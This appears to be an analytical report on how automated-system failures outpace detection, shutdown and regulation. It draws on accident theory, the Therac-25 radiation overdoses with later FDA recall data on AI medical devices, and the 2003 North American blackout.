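# When automated systems fail faster than organisations can govern them: lessons from past technologies for AI deployment

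## How failures can outrun governance: terms and theories

An automated system carries out a task without a person approving each step. Examples include trading software, the controller of a hospital radiation machine, and a government program that calculates debts. Each has a control structure, which is the people, rules, monitors and stopping mechanisms that keep the system within safe limits, from the operator up to the regulator. The parts of that structure work at very different speeds. A program can repeat a faulty action thousands of times in a minute. Its supervisors may need several minutes to understand an alarm, or days to recognise a problem if there is no alarm and the first sign is a customer's complaint. A regulator usually takes years, because it has to investigate, consult and draft rules before it can bind anyone.

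Three durations measure the gap between failure and governance. *Time to detect* runs from the start of a failure until someone able to act recognises it. A technician who sees the fault but has no authority to shut the machine down does not count. *Time to stop* runs from detection until the harmful activity ends. *Time to rule* runs from the first serious failure of a given kind until a binding requirement aimed at that kind of failure takes effect.

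For a single failure, a simple relation connects the first two durations to the damage:

harm ≈ rate of harm × (time to detect + time to stop)

Take an invented fault that costs $10,000 a minute. If staff notice it after twenty minutes and need ten more to halt it, the loss is $300,000. Better monitoring that cuts detection to two minutes brings the loss down to $120,000. But if the owner then replaces the system with one that works ten times as fast, and the same people watch it in the same way, the same fault costs $1.2 million. (The Knight Capital failure of August 2012 allows the same sum with real figures.)

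The relation assumes a steady rate of harm. Many failures speed up as they spread, so the total harm grows more than in proportion to the delay. If the rate doubles every five minutes, halving a thirty-minute delay cuts the harm by a factor of nine. Other failures, such as aircraft crashes, do their harm all at once. For a fleet, the rate therefore has to mean expected harm per day (the chance of a crash on each flight, times the flights per day, times the people on board), which accumulates until someone grounds the fleet.

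Time to rule is not part of the relation because it affects whether a failure happens again. Until a binding requirement takes effect, other organisations are still free to run the same kind of system with the same weakness. A precursor is an earlier fault, warning or near miss that shared causes with the later failure. It gives these organisations and their regulators a chance to act sooner. A short time to rule can be misleading if the rule is a narrow fix, which prevents the exact fault from recurring but leaves its wider cause in place.

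### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that parts affect one another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. In such systems, small independent failures will sooner or later combine in some unforeseen way and spread before the operators have worked out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare.

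Perrow was also sceptical of safety devices, because each one adds complexity. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of his examples. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The theory therefore predicts that safeguards will contribute to some accidents, and that a repaired system will fail again in some new way. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be extremely serious.

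The reply came from research on high-reliability organisations, which Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, traces to Berkeley in the mid-1980s. She and her colleagues asked how some hazardous organisations go for long periods with almost no disasters. By her test, an organisation qualified if it had avoided catastrophic failure on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. The group studied two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, utility grid management and firefighting teams. They attributed the good records to agreement that safety ranks alongside performance, drilled staff with authority to act on the spot, learning from near misses, and redundancy, meaning spare equipment and overlapping checks. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. If these researchers are right, good organisation can make it possible to stop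 failures quickly even when the technology is dangerous.

The two schools disagree about redundancy, which the Berkeley group counted as a protection and Perrow counted as a hazard. They also disagree about whether organisation can prevent serious accidents indefinitely. Dulac and colleagues think that the two sides were describing different kinds of system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can also delay a landing or divert the plane. By Perrow's definitions neither system is tightly coupled, so neither system's safety record refutes his theory. Even the seaman's authority is narrow, because he can abort a landing but cannot order one.

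Leveson promotes a rival theory, which is a reason for some caution. Still, her criticism seems sound, because it rests partly on the Berkeley group's own statement that the organisations it studied had nearly complete technical knowledge. The criticism also implies that asking whether an automated system has a safe direction in which anyone may push it, and whether there is time to do so, is more useful than asking whether its owners have a good safety culture.

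### Warnings, lost feedback and the human monitor

Perrow's accidents surprise everyone, but some people were not surprised by the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied that accident and drew from it the idea of the normalisation of deviance, which is the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this happened. Engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets, and each safe return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. By the night before the launch, the burden of proof had reversed, and the engineers who urged delay had to show that flying was unsafe.

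This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe, and their organisation had given them reasons to believe it. Barkett and colleagues list four mechanisms that recur in the literature: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, an internal division of labour that keeps safety information from the people who decide, and regulators who slowly become collaborators. If these mechanisms are at work, records from before the failure should show precursors, people who noticed them, and formal decisions to tolerate them.

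That is hard to reconcile with Perrow. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the study of disasters to AI and call the unforeseeable accident a common misconception. They argue that people knew the hazards behind the famous disasters beforehand, but social, political and economic factors kept anyone from acting. If so, the time to detect often depends less on instruments than on whose observations are taken seriously. Hindsight makes this view look stronger than it is, though, because warnings stand out once the outcome is known, and Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of normalisation exists only after the disaster. They do suggest a partial test that needs no disaster, which is to check what prompts an organisation to revise its safety policies. Revising them in response to new safety information would suggest that it is learning, while revising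 them in response to competitors' moves would suggest that it is drifting.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. She starts from a constraint, such as the rule that power must never be on while the door to a high-voltage source is open, and asks who or what enforces it. Each level of the control structure constrains the level below and needs feedback from it. Each controller, human or automatic, also needs a reasonably accurate model of what it controls. An accident happens when the structure fails to enforce a constraint, which can occur without any component breaking. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Every part met its specification, but the landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded. The software treated these as touchdown, as its engineers had programmed it to, and shut down the engines too early.

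The same analysis applies to institutions. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had earlier closed a government water-testing laboratory, and nobody required the private laboratories that replaced it to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries, so the officials in charge had the same duties but no longer got the feedback. Leveson and her colleagues call this asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes but the parts that depend on it do not. They add that cuts to safety work usually cause no accident for some time, which makes the next cut look harmless, a point their account shares with Vaughan's.

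An investigator using Leveson's theory looks for missing feedback, controllers with an outdated picture of the system, and a recent change made to only one part of it. The theory's weakness is that it is so broad that almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control, and it is hard to say what would count against it. It is probably more useful for guiding investigations than for predicting accidents.

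In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, chiefly watching a machine that normally runs itself and taking over when it goes wrong. People do both badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. The skill needed to take over decays with disuse, so the operator is out of practice when the job is hardest.

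Speed makes matters worse, because nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time if it decides faster than a person can and on more factors. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". She thought manual shutdown was enough if the process could run on for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she asked for a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. Perrow reached the same conclusion, but Bainbridge based hers on the limits of human attention and, unlike him, made an exception for processes with an automatic response that works. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, cannot simply be switched off, so someone or something must stabilise them.

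If she is right, the official human safeguard will act late or not at all, and will often take the blame. Kroll and colleagues see this pattern in the case of the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018. Footage from inside the car showed that the safety driver was in a poor position to intervene. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

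### Why rules come late

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, offered an explanation in 1980 for the time to rule, which none of these theories explains. It is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in the life of a technology, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) repeats his example of the car, which would have been easy to redesign in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the air pollution. The later difficulty is partly technical, because other things have come to depend on the technology, and partly political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, describes the political part of the dilemma: groups with an interest in keeping the technology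 have by then formed around it, and they obstruct control.

Genus and Stirling complain, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), that Collingridge's remedy gets less attention than the dilemma. He wanted decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that their mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little harm while they last, and can be repaired quickly and cheaply. These conditions nearly match the terms of the harm relation: a short time to detect, a low rate of harm, and a short time to stop. He also recommended keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Staged rollout, where an engineer releases a software change to a small share of machines and widens it only if they stay healthy, follows much the same logic.

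Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that someone who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot know how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a monitor for air pollution. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted, and developers racing to market may reasonably choose the less flexible path. The objection is strong against Collingridge's claim that prediction is hopeless but weaker against the remedy because, as Croy observes, few technologies are as new as the car was in 1908. The electric car of 1990, for example, had eighty years of evidence behind it.

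Collingridge's dilemma implies that binding rules will tend to come only after a serious failure, and will meet resistance from an industry that has already built around the old practice. The dilemma is an excuse for the delay only if the hazard really was unknown. If precursors had already revealed the hazard, a long delay needs another explanation, and Vaughan's is the obvious candidate.

### How the cases were chosen

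Eight cases test these theories. The first is the Therac-25 radiation machine in the 1980s, and the last is a group of incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026. AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or using accounts, with little step-by-step human approval. The other six cases are a blackout, two failures in financial markets, a welfare-debt scheme, an airliner, and a pair of worldwide software updates.

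The cases were chosen to meet three conditions. Each has a well-documented public investigation, which is needed to establish when the failure began and who knew about it. In each, an automated system caused or spread the harm. Finally, the controls that should have contained the failure were missing, untested or voluntary, which is the situation where the theories have most to explain. The same questions apply to every case: how fast the harm built up, who had warning, who could stop it, how long a binding rule took, and whether the fix lasted.

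This report includes all eight cases because they failed, so they can show how a failure developed faster than the people responsible for it could respond, but not how often that happens. Only evidence from whole industries can begin to answer that question.

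## Therac-25: overdoses from a software-controlled radiation machine, 1985–1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state corporation, began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, in late 1982. Clinics installed eleven, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, machines at four clinics gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from complications of the radiation.

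According to *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later retelling of the case, nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which Leveson and Turner pieced together from lawsuit depositions, letters and the files of the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They could learn very little about how AECL managed its software, so the account is stronger on the hospitals and regulators than on the company. It also fits Leveson's theory of accidents fairly well, which is unsurprising because she co-wrote it.

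### Software in place of hardware

The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration and the electrons entered the patient directly. For deeper tumours, the machine put a target in the beam's path to convert the electrons into X-rays, and a filter behind the target to even out the dose. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A turntable carried the equipment for both modes. In its third position, a mirror and a light showed the operator where the beam would fall, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

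If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, nothing weakens it before it reaches the patient. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, which physically stop the beam from starting unless the right equipment is in place. AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept their interlocks. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL did not duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software checks for much of the protection.

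AECL trusted the software largely because of its age. A single programmer had developed it over several years from Therac-6 code begun in 1972, and AECL had borrowed other routines from the Therac-20. When the FDA later asked for a test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed because its staff had tested the hardware and software over many years. In its March 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any that remained out of the analysis. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion (10⁻¹¹), without justifying the number.

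Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had a Therac-20 whose fuses blew as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it, then stopped blowing for months. After two of the Therac-25 overdoses, he traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing on the console, and then to the same bug that had caused those overdoses. The Therac-20's protective circuits had kept the beam off. Much of the software's good safety record was therefore due to hardware that AECL had removed from the Therac-25. The blown fuses were an early sign of the bug, but they looked like a nuisance because the circuits prevented any harm.

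### Two faults in the code

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once and passed information between them through shared variables in memory. Nothing reliably prevented one task from acting on a value that another was about to change. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which task gets there first. The fault behind the overdoses in Tyler, Texas, worked as follows:

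1. The operator entered a prescription, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task then marked data entry as complete.
2. The set-up task loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began to adjust the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electrons, and returned to the command line.
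4. The set-up task was supposed to look for edits while it waited. But it looked only if a certain flag was on, and the program cleared that flag after the first of several magnet delays. It missed any later edit.
5. Another task read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The set-up task finished, found data entry marked complete, and let the treatment go ahead.

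The screen now showed electron mode and the turntable was set for electrons, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. The software appears not to have checked whether all three matched.

Only an operator who typed quickly could trigger this fault, so testers who worked slowly and carefully would never have seen it. AECL had made fast entry easier after operators complained that entering a treatment plan took too long, changing the program so that they could copy values by pressing the return key. The physicist at Tyler had to practise before he could edit quickly enough to reproduce the failure.

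A different fault caused the January 1987 overdose in Yakima, Washington. Before a treatment, the set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for other events, and it added one to a counter each time. A second routine checked the position of the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only values from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, with the turntable still in the mirror position, the program skipped the check and turned on the full beam.

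If the timing of the press was effectively random, the chance of the variable being zero was about 1 in 256. A tester who repeated the sequence fifty times would have had less than a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. AECL corrected it by making the program set the variable to a fixed nonzero number instead of adding one. Leveson and Turner think the individual bugs mattered less than the decision to build a machine in which a single software error could kill, and the Therac-20 is good evidence for their view.

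### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of those exposed. Later estimates of the Therac-25 patients' doses were as high as 25,000 rads, though over a small area. The table shows the exchange between hospital and manufacturer after each overdose.

| Overdose | What the hospital reported | What AECL replied | How long it took |
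| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marietta, Georgia, 3 June 1985 | The physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam | It could not | 3 days |
| Hamilton, Ontario, 26 July 1985 | An apparent radiation injury to the hip | A switch on the turntable had probably failed; modifications had made the machine far safer | About 7 weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | A striped burn and a possible overdose | Neither the machine nor an operator could have caused the damage; there had been no similar cases | 24 days |
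| Tyler, Texas, 21 March 1986 | A suspected electric shock and an unexplained "Malfunction 54" | An overdose was impossible; there might be an electrical problem | 1 day of tests; the clinic resumed treatment after 17 days |
| Tyler, Texas, 11 April 1986 | A second burn with the same message, which the physicist then reproduced | AECL at first could not reproduce the error, then measured 25,000 rads | 2 days |
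| Yakima, Washington, 17 January 1987 | A burn across the treatment area | Tests showed no fault at first; AECL then found the counter error | 9 days until AECL gave users detailed instructions |

AECL disputed the first row. It told the FDA that nobody had reported the Marietta injury before it received the patient's lawsuit in March 1986, and that the physicist had merely asked some "rather odd questions". Leveson and Turner point out that the patient had sued in November 1985, so some AECL administrators must have known earlier. When she said during the treatment that the machine had burned her, the technician replied that this was not possible. Her doctors had never seen an overdose on that scale, and they kept sending her back for more treatment on the same machine.

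During the first overdose at Tyler, the operator could not see or hear the patient from outside the shielded room because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. After she started the beam, the machine paused and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The sensors had saturated, which made a massive overdose look like an underdose. She pressed the key to proceed, as she normally did after a pause, and the machine fired again as the patient was getting up to look for help. He pounded on the door until she opened it. The clinic treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day.

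Each burst at Tyler probably lasted less than a second, too short for a person to interrupt, but people could have taken the other machines out of use sooner. The staff at Hamilton suspected an overdose within three days and took their machine out of service. AECL, the only organisation that could correct all eleven machines, took just over ten months from the first overdose to accept that a Therac-25 could overdose a patient. Five of the six overdoses occurred in that time.

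### Why the warnings did not combine

No single hospital had enough evidence to work out what was wrong. The staff at Yakima considered chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin, then settled on "cause unknown". They would probably have reasoned differently had they known about Marietta and Hamilton. But AECL denied in its February 1986 reply that there had been similar injuries, and according to the Tyler physicist, its staff told him the same a month later. After Hamilton, the company had written to four American users asking them to check the turntable by eye, without mentioning that a patient had been hurt.

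It is hard to tell whether this was concealment or disorder. FDA investigators commented that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, which may explain much of it. Every report went to a company that had already told its customers that overdoses were impossible, and the hospitals had no regular way to share information with one another. The users formed their own group only in 1986, and at its first meeting they complained about how little information they received. At a March 1987 meeting with AECL and the regulators, they agreed on a list of changes within a day.

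The machine also gave so many false alarms that real ones did not stand out. Error messages often consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could clear a "treatment pause" with a single keypress, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, except that the operators were not knowingly accepting a risk, because nobody had told them that a pause could indicate one.

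AECL's handling of each accident made the next one harder to recognise. It could not reproduce the supposed switch failure at Hamilton and admitted to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. Yet it told hospitals that its narrow modifications had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, which persuaded people to stop looking for the wider cause. The physicist at Yakima later cited that number as a reason his staff had ruled out an overdose.

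In September 1985 a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to measure the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for such an interlock and for dose-rate malfunctions to stop treatment outright. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three and installed no independent interlock until after the second Yakima overdose. The interlock would probably have prevented that overdose, because the turntable was in the wrong position, but it would probably not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the position the operator wanted and the beam was wrong.

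### What the regulator could do

The FDA did not test the Therac-25 before it went on sale. It required only a premarket notification, now usually called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. The Therac-25 could qualify because it resembled older accelerators, even though it relied more on software for safety than they did.

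The FDA's powers after an accident were also limited. Under the device law, it could not order a recall without going to court, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress. A separate law on radiation safety gave it more power over the Therac-25. After the Texas health department told it about the Tyler accidents, the FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May 1986 and required AECL to notify buyers and submit a corrective plan for approval. AECL had already sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape its switch contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger.

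AECL submitted the first version of the plan in June 1986, and over the following months the FDA repeatedly asked for specifications, test plans and clearer error messages. Clinics were still treating patients under the temporary instructions in January 1987, when the second Yakima patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented this overdose, but the company had not yet installed them.

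On 10 February 1987, ten months after AECL had confirmed the overdose at Tyler, the FDA asked the company to tell clinics to stop routine use, and Canada's health department did the same. An FDA official wrote that his agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail, so it now insisted on hardware protection as well. The final plan of July 1987 included a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did, and an independent reading of the turntable's position. Leveson and Turner consider the FDA's response impressive for an agency with little experience of software, and its eventual demands seem well chosen. Its mistake was to let treatment continue while it negotiated, though stopping eleven machines would have delayed treatment for cancer patients.

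The reporting rules had done little to bring the problem to the FDA's attention. Since 13 December 1984, manufacturers had been required to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, but hospitals had not. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), a summary of testimony to Congress, states that in any given year only about a quarter of the manufacturers that the FDA expected to report did so. GAO found from FDA data that in nearly half of the most serious recalls of 1983 to 1988, the agency had no such report when it assessed the danger.

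In 1990, about five years after the Marietta overdose, Congress amended the law to require health-care facilities to report incidents to the manufacturer and the FDA. The FDA therefore no longer depended on the manufacturer to tell it about incidents. The requirement might have made little difference at Marietta or in the first Yakima case, however, because staff there concluded only long afterwards that the machine was to blame, and so probably would not have filed a report at the time.

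### Later accidents and today's AI devices

A series of overdoses in Spain suggests that the wider lesson had not spread far. In December 1990 a technician repaired an electron accelerator at a hospital in Zaragoza. Staff put it back into service on 10 December, and the overdoses continued until 20 December even though the affected patients developed burns immediately. The International Atomic Energy Agency counted at least 27 injured patients, 11 of whom died from the overexposure. In ten days the machine had injured more than four times as many patients as the Therac-25 is known to have overdosed in nineteen months. Better programming would not have prevented the accident, because it began with a repair, and American reporting law did not apply in Spain. But an independent measurement of the dose before staff treated the first patient would probably have revealed the fault, and a rule that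 an unexplained burn takes the machine out of use might have done so too.

Recalls of medical devices that use AI are a more relevant test for the FDA. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 78% of the cleared devices are for radiology. Most of the cleared devices reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, as the Therac-25 did. Most also interpret images or measurements and deliver no treatment, so a failure usually means a wrong reading, which a doctor may or may not catch.

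*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. By the study's estimate, only 3.4% of the 950 devices had a recall in their first year.

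More worryingly, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation to recall and found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But for a typical device with no safety problems on record, the estimated risk of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Both studies started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so their results are not independent. I would conclude only that untested devices probably fail somewhat more often.

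In their data, the median recalled device had been on the market for 458 days. Only 14 of the 43 recalled devices had a matching problem report in the FDA's database, and 22 had none in either that database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. Ren and colleagues matched reports by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. A minor defect can also lead to a recall without having injured anyone. Even so, more than thirty years after Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals, manufacturers were still recalling many devices that had no earlier report in the FDA's database.

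## The North American blackout of 2003 and the end of voluntary grid rules

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in northern Ohio spread across eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario. The blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

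The U.S. and Canadian governments ordered a joint investigation the next day. The investigators had computer logs, relay data and transcripts of the control rooms' telephone calls, so the chronology in the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) is accurate to the second for many of the events in Ohio. Nobody could reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents that precisely.

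### An afternoon without alarms

When a power line fails, its load moves at once to the remaining lines. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one line or power plant. After a loss, the industry's standards gave them 30 minutes to make the grid able to survive another. They could change the output of power plants or, as a last resort, cut off some customers (load-shedding).

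The blackout began on the network of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), could monitor the lines it shared with FirstEnergy. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability in FirstEnergy's area, and PJM did the same for AEP.

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
| --- | --- | --- |
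| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but the major lines are working | The alarm software fails, and nobody acts on it |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP calls at 14:32; the operators have no alarm and drop the matter |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line fails | No alarm; when AEP calls again at 15:19 about the earlier fault, the operator sees no problem |
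| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line fails | Power plants report voltage spikes, and MISO calls about an overload |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing is updating |
| 15:39–16:08 | Sixteen smaller lines fail | At about 15:45 the shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins | FirstEnergy has declared no emergency and shed no load |

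The operators took 88 minutes to realise that their computers had failed. They began to understand the state of their lines about 40 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin failed, which left about 20 minutes before the cascade. When PJM called at 15:56 to warn of an overload on Sammis–Star, FirstEnergy still thought the trouble lay outside its own system.

MISO might have caught the problem, but its monitoring software had not been working since 12:15. An analyst had switched off the program's automatic five-minute runs to trace an error. He corrected the error, forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. Missing data about a line in southern Ohio then kept the program from working until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

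AEP and PJM recognised an overload, and at 15:35 they began arranging to cut scheduled power sales across the region. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to take effect, and the investigators calculated that these ones would have made little difference anyway. Only FirstEnergy could have relieved the lines, by shedding load around Cleveland.

### A monitor that failed silently

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. When its server failed at 14:41, a standby server took over as designed, but it received the stalled program too and failed 13 minutes later. The computer staff restarted the first server at 15:08, and their diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not check with the control room. The standby offered good protection against a broken machine but none against a fault that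 moved with the software, which supports Perrow's doubts about redundancy.

The cause was a race condition, the same type of programming error as in the Therac-25. General Electric, which had supplied the system, took about eight weeks to find it in roughly a million lines of code. The physicist at Tyler had to learn to type faster to reproduce the Therac-25 failure, but General Electric's engineers had to slow their program down by inserting delays, according to The Register (2004).

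Most of FirstEnergy's monitoring system still worked, and it continued to send accurate measurements to AEP and MISO. But nothing in the system warned operators that the alarms had stopped working. If they had known, they could have searched the screens by hand, which would have been slow, or sent people to the substations, as they did once they understood the problem. Instead, they took the lack of alarms as evidence that the lines were fine, so they dismissed callers who said otherwise.

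Suppose an operator believes that the alarm reports 99 of every 100 line failures. When the alarm is silent, the operator lowers the estimated odds of a failure by a factor of about 100, and a caller's evidence has to be strong enough to overcome that. If the alarm is dead, its silence is not evidence of anything, but an operator who doesn't know this discounts the caller just as heavily. An operator who knew the alarm was broken would still be willing to listen to other evidence.

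FirstEnergy's staff told the investigators that the alarms had failed before, and one operator said that the failure did not surprise him. The company had already decided to replace the system. Its staff knew about the weakness and had grown used to it, which is closer to Vaughan's normalisation of deviance than anything the Therac-25 operators did. The company said, however, that it had never seen this particular kind of failure. CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure* reports that it afterwards applied General Electric's fixes and sped up the replacement.

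### An hour of decline, then seven minutes

The three large lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 had all touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. One of them, Harding–Chamberlin, was carrying only 44% of its rated load at the time. Sammis–Star failed instead because its protective relay, which disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit, measured low voltage and high current. An overload in a weakened grid can produce the same readings as a short circuit, and the relay could not distinguish the two.

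Other relays then wrongly disconnected their lines in the same way, and each disconnected line pushed its load onto the next. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The line failures in Ohio had cut off about 600 MW over roughly half an hour. Nearly all the remaining 61,000 MW was lost in the seven minutes after Sammis–Star failed, most of it in the last three, which was too fast for anyone to intervene. The relays that spread the blackout were safety devices, much as Perrow would have expected. However, they also protected equipment from damage, and automatic load-shedding helped some areas keep their power.

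According to the investigators' model, shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout. The grid eventually lost about 40 times as much. Shedding that load in 20 minutes would have been hard, because FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding in place, could operate few of the necessary switches remotely, and had never trained its operators on a simulator. An operator who blacks out part of a city to prevent a wider blackout also cannot prove afterwards that it was coming. The task force evidently saw this as an obstacle, because it asked for operators who shed load under approved guidelines to be protected from liability and retaliation.

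Grid operators have successfully shed load by hand, cutting power to some customers to prevent a wider blackout. On 2 July 1996 a blackout affected 2 million people in the western United States and neighbouring regions. Similar conditions returned the next day, and when the voltage around Boise, Idaho, began to collapse, the operator shed load manually and contained the disturbance. It presumably helped that everyone had just seen the previous day's blackout.

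### Four decades of voluntary standards

A blackout on 9 November 1965 had affected 30 million people in much of the same region. A relay in Ontario disconnected one of five lines carrying power towards Toronto, and the other four failed within 2.5 seconds. Congress considered a reliability law in 1967 but did not pass it. Instead, the utilities founded the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968 to coordinate their own standards.

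NERC's members voted on its standards and funded it through their dues. Like AI companies' voluntary commitments, the standards depended on companies choosing to follow them. NERC's regional councils could audit a utility, but the utility did not have to fix the problems the auditors found. After the 2003 blackout, NERC identified seven violations by FirstEnergy, MISO and PJM, but it had no power to penalise them.

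Experts investigated each major blackout between 1965 and 2003 and recommended improvements, but NERC had no effective way to track whether anyone carried them out. Untrimmed trees contributed to the outages of July and August 1996 and to the 2003 blackout, as did operators' inability to see how weak the grid had become.

Voluntary standards probably worked better when a few experienced utilities ran the grid and had little competition. In the 1990s, competition brought in new companies, put heavier loads on the lines, and made utilities less willing to pay for reliability that earned them nothing. Enforcement of the safety rules did not change along with the market, which is a clear case of Leveson's asynchronous evolution.

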